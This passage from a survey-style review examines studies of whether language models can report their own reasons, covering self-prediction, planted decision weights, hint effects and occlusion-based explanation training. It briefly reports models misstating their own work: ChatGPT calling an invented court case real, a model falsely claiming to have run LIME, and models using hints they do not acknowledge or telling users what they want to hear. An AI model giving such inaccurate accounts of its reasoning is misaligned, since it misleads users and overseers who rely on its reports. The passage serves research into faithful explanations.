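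These rewritten explanations raised exact matches by only 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points, compared with 8.1 to 8.9 for the fixed wording with the same sentence and word. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain for Llama was 0.6 points for the rewritten version and 3.9 for the fixed wording. Hong and Roth conclude that fluent explanations aren't necessarily useful.

The rewriting's omissions may matter more than its style. In the Woolf example, the original sentence includes both his invention of a method to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and his patent on the engine in 1805. GPT-4o mini kept the patent and dropped the invention. The result is a reasonable summary of why the model answered "Arthur Woolf", but it would no longer help a predictor with a question about 1804. The rewriting may therefore have preserved the explanation while removing leaked facts from the passage that help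 with other questions. Repeating the test with the passage visible to predictors would show whether narration loses anything that users need to understand the model.

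## Does a model have access to its own reasons, and can training improve its reports?

Observers predicted a model's answers nearly as well from another model's explanation as from its own. This may be because models have no special knowledge of why they answer as they do. Some researchers argue that such knowledge is impossible in principle, while others have tried to detect it or to create it by training.

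### The argument from lack of access

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, bases his scepticism on how a model writes an explanation:

1. A model gives an answer, and a user asks it to explain that answer.
2. To reply, the model runs again and generates text one token at a time, just as it did for the answer.
3. A description of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the parameters, or the activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) behind the answer.
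4. If the model can't get at that information while it writes, the text can't reflect the mechanism.

Sarkar thinks it makes no difference whether the user asks for the answer and the explanation together or separately. He calls the explanation an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. In one of his examples, lawyers in New York asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had invented was real. It replied that the case was real and that legal databases contained it, but this reply was just more generated text. Sarkar proposes that chatbots decline to explain their own behaviour and instead offer arguments for and against the answer.

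The fourth step is conditional, and Sarkar doesn't establish that the condition holds. In the transformer networks behind current language models, each new token depends partly on activations from all the earlier tokens, including those that led to the answer. So when the explanation follows in the same conversation, that information is available to the model. Experiments are needed to show whether the model uses it to describe itself. ChatGPT-5's false claim to have run LIME shows that a model can describe its methods without using this information, but not that it always does.

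A report can also be accurate without any inspection, as when a model imitates people in both its answers and its explanations. A model that can predict its own behaviour could report accurately even when its answer depends on something no person would mention. If it correctly predicts that its answer to "not good" would change without the "not", it can truthfully report that the "not" made the difference. Both kinds of report can be faithful by the behavioural standard, so a model's lack of access to its reasons is a reason to check its explanations but doesn't make them false.

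Herrewijnen and colleagues accept Sarkar's argument and add two of their own. First, asking for an explanation can change the decision, though asking in a follow-up question avoids this. Second, models tend to please their users and may give whatever reason a user would like to hear. A model with perfect access to its reasons could still do this, so bad explanations don't prove that a model lacks access.

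### Predicting one's own answers

Researchers usually test for privileged access, meaning that a model knows something about itself that an outsider with the same evidence doesn't. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether they would continue a sequence with an even or an odd number, without first writing the number or any reasoning. The researchers then ran each prompt in a separate session to check the prediction.

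Without training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The table shows how often each was right on new data sets.

| Model to predict | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
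| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, even with more examples.

In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On new prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

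Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". Self-simulation would be enough for some explanations, because comparing two simulated answers shows whether a word matters. But a model that predicts its own answers correctly 49% of the time would get both right only about a quarter of the time, if its errors were independent. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, models also often mispredicted their own answers to edited records.

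The models did not do as well with longer outputs. They predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, no better than if they had guessed the most common answer. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. This result is the most relevant to explanations, because being swayed by a user is much more like a hidden reason than the second letter of a word is.

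Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each may simply be easier to predict for a model that resembles it. A stricter comparison would use a near twin, such as a model built in the same way from a different random starting point. They tested 21 open models without extra training. For pairs of sentences that differ slightly in grammar, they measured each model's preference as

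log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. They then asked the model which sentence was better English. If models could consult their own probabilities, their replies should match those probabilities better than a twin's. In fact, the replies matched another model's probabilities to the extent that the two models were similar, with no extra benefit when they were the same model.

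These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, who also found little self-knowledge before training. A twin that simulates itself would also predict the original model well, so the original's lack of an advantage over its twin doesn't rule out self-simulation. This lack of an advantage suggests that whatever a model knows about itself may be equally true of closely related models.

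Other researchers use stricter criteria for introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) examines whether a model can report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, better than another model that sees only the same prompt and output. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even privileged access isn't enough, and that a model must also represent its internal states as such. A model uses internal states to label a review, but that doesn't show that it observes them. By this standard, self-simulation doesn't count as introspection.

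Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models or better, so the models may not have needed access to their activations.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a lighter definition of introspection that doesn't require immediate awareness. This definition seems sufficient for explanations, because someone refused a loan needs the stated reason to be true, whether the model found it by observing its activations or by simulating its answers.

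### Decision weights with a known answer

A model can predict its answer without knowing the reason for it, and reasons are harder to test because nobody has the correct importance scores to compare with. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created an answer key by planting the reasons themselves. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing a flat. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each one. The character always chose the option with the higher total

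w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where each w is a weight and each a is the value of an attribute on a common scale. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights.

Suppose that only two attributes differ, and that Macbeth's weights are 40 for size and −60 for ceiling height.

| | Size | Ceiling height | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat A | 0.9 | 0.8 | −12 |
| Flat B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 |

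Macbeth prefers flat B to flat A by 20 points. B's smaller size contributes 40 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −16, and its lower ceiling contributes −60 × (0.2 − 0.8) = +36. These are the correct importance scores for choosing B rather than A. Occlusion and Shapley's method would both give these scores with flat A as the baseline, because the attributes don't interact. Someone relying on common sense would wrongly count the lower ceiling against B, since most people prefer high ceilings.

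To check what the models had learned, the researchers first had them make new choices and estimated the weights that best fitted those choices. These estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models didn't state a choice in these sessions, so they couldn't infer their weights from one. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the estimated ones.

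| When the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before learning the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising reports on other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters as examples and tested them on the other half. The resulting correlations approach 0.80, which is the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights. Even perfectly accurate reports might not reach a correlation of 1, because the weights they are compared with are estimated from a limited number of choices.

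Training models to report their weights also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the researchers hadn't planted any weights. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence that models have access to their own reasons, because a model may use the same common sense to guess what a character would want and to describe those wants.

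The experiment is good evidence that models can report reasons they couldn't have guessed, but weaker evidence that they found those reasons by introspection. Someone who read 50 of Macbeth's choices could learn that he dislikes high ceilings, and use that knowledge to choose for him and to describe his taste. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected, and acknowledge that training on the choices may also have taught the models to report the weights. The researchers also asked only for a character's general weights, whereas a user who asks why the model chose flat B wants the contributions to that choice, −16 and +36.

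### Reporting the effect of a hint

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models' reports about single answers. They added hints such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, picking the letter at random. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, earlier researchers had found that models use such hints but acknowledge them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

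Li and colleagues ran each model with and without the hint, which amounts to occlusion with the hint as the feature. They then trained an explainer to predict, from a question and its hint, whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the answer would be without it. They used about 12,600 questions for training and 1,400 for testing. The table shows how often the explainer got both parts right.

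| Model to explain | Itself, after training | The other model, after training | Itself, untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Before training, Qwen wrote in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although removal changed about two thirds of its answers in the test set. Its untrained score of 8.9% looks too low, however. Qwen nearly always wrote that its answer would stay the same, and when the answer did stay the same, it had named the right letter 96.4% of the time. It should therefore have been completely right on at least a fifth of the questions, so the improvement from training may be smaller than the table suggests. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two trained explainers.

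Much of Qwen's 25-point advantage over Llama could come from its ability to reproduce its own answers, with little insight into how it uses hints. Qwen could answer each question again while ignoring the hint, and report that its answer would change whenever the new answer differed from the hinted letter. This strategy would work well if Qwen followed most hints, and it seems to have done so. A random letter matches a model's own answer about a quarter of the time, so removing the hints would change about 75% of Qwen's answers if it followed every hint, and the actual figure was 67%. Llama could use the same strategy to explain Qwen, but would go wrong where the two models answer the question differently.

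The results for Llama fit this account. The hints it received were less direct, giving a letter as the answer to "the previous, unrelated question", and removing them changed only 37% of its answers. So an explainer had to judge whether Llama would take the hint, and Llama's advantage over Qwen was only seven points. Binder and colleagues had found no advantage when models predicted whether a follow-up question would sway them. But Llama was also a weaker explainer in general, so the smaller gap may have more than one cause.

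Another task suggests that closely related models share much of this access. The explainers had to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. That model's own descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100, those of its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0, and Qwen's scored 70.3. The results of Song and colleagues would lead us to expect this pattern.

Training also changes the explainer but not the model it explains, so the trained Qwen explains the version from before training. A developer would have to keep both versions or repeat the hint tests on the trained one. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and advise checking such reports against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

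### Learning from computed explanations

Occlusion can also teach a model to explain ordinary answers. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used two versions of Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned relative of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each text, they used occlusion to find the most influential word. From this word they built explanations in three styles:

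- Attribution: name the word.
- Redaction: repeat the text with the word blanked out.
- Counterfactual: replace the word with one that suits the second most probable label.

For each style, they trained a separate copy of the model on 50,000 explanations, mixed with 10,000 of Tulu's original training examples to preserve its other skills. An explanation passed if the edit it described changed the model's answer in a new session. The table shows the larger model's pass rates before and after training, when it could use only one word.

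| Style | Sentiment of tweets | How one sentence relates to another | News topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both model sizes, pass rates rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training on the correct labels instead of explanations usually changed pass rates little or lowered them, so extra practice at the tasks doesn't account for the gains.

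The 25.5% pass rate is low partly because removing a single word often can't change an answer. On the tweets, which have only two labels, the computed word is the best possible choice, and removing it changed the larger model's answer in 30.4% of a sample of training texts. Training closed about 70% of the gap between the larger model's original score and the best possible score, and about 80% of the gap for the smaller model. After training, the models could name a word without the many runs that occlusion needs.

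The explanation style affected how far the gains transferred. When Doi and colleagues let the larger model list as many words as it liked for the tweets, its pass rate rose from 23.4% to 43.5%. When they compared explanations with the same number of words, only attribution improved consistently. Attribution was also the only style with reliable gains on unfamiliar tasks. After training on tweets, the larger model's pass rate rose by 7.2 points for pairs of sentences and 4.4 points for news. Improvements also carried over between styles, with a model trained only to name words for tweets getting better at redactions and counterfactuals.

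### Better self-reports or better test scores?

Training could raise these pass rates without teaching a model anything about itself, because the model might learn only to name the word most typical of a label. Doi and colleagues looked for such fixed habits in the larger model after attribution training on tweets. Its successful explanations featured words such as "not" and "hate" for tweets, and "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news. They took the change in vocabulary as a sign of a more general ability. But someone who knew nothing about the model would also pick "Stocks" from a business headline. Choosing typical words would work in all three styles too, so the transfer between styles doesn't show whether the model learned anything about itself.

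Researchers could test this by training Tulu on explanations computed from a different model's answers. If that improved Tulu's explanations of its own answers just as much, the original training would have taught it which words tend to matter in such texts. A much smaller improvement would mean that the original training had taught it something specific to its own answers.

Planting a habit in the model would be a stronger test. After the explanation training, a researcher could train the model, using labels alone, to call any review that mentions "Tuesday" negative. The researcher would use occlusion to confirm that the model had learned the habit, then ask it which word mattered most in "A boring film I saw on Tuesday". A model that had only learned to pick typical words would say "boring". An answer of "Tuesday" would be hard to explain unless the model had some knowledge of its own behaviour.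 A copy without the habit should not name "Tuesday" for the same review.

None of these training studies ran that test. Plunkett and colleagues came closest, because nobody could guess their random weights. But their models learned all the planted weights before they practised reporting, so the practice may have taught them only how to express what they had already stored, for example when to use negative numbers. Changing the weights after the practice and asking again without further examples would test this. The changed-behaviour experiment in *Looking Inward* used this order, and GPT-4o's predictions followed the change, but they concerned simple properties of its outputs, such as the second letter, not its reasons.
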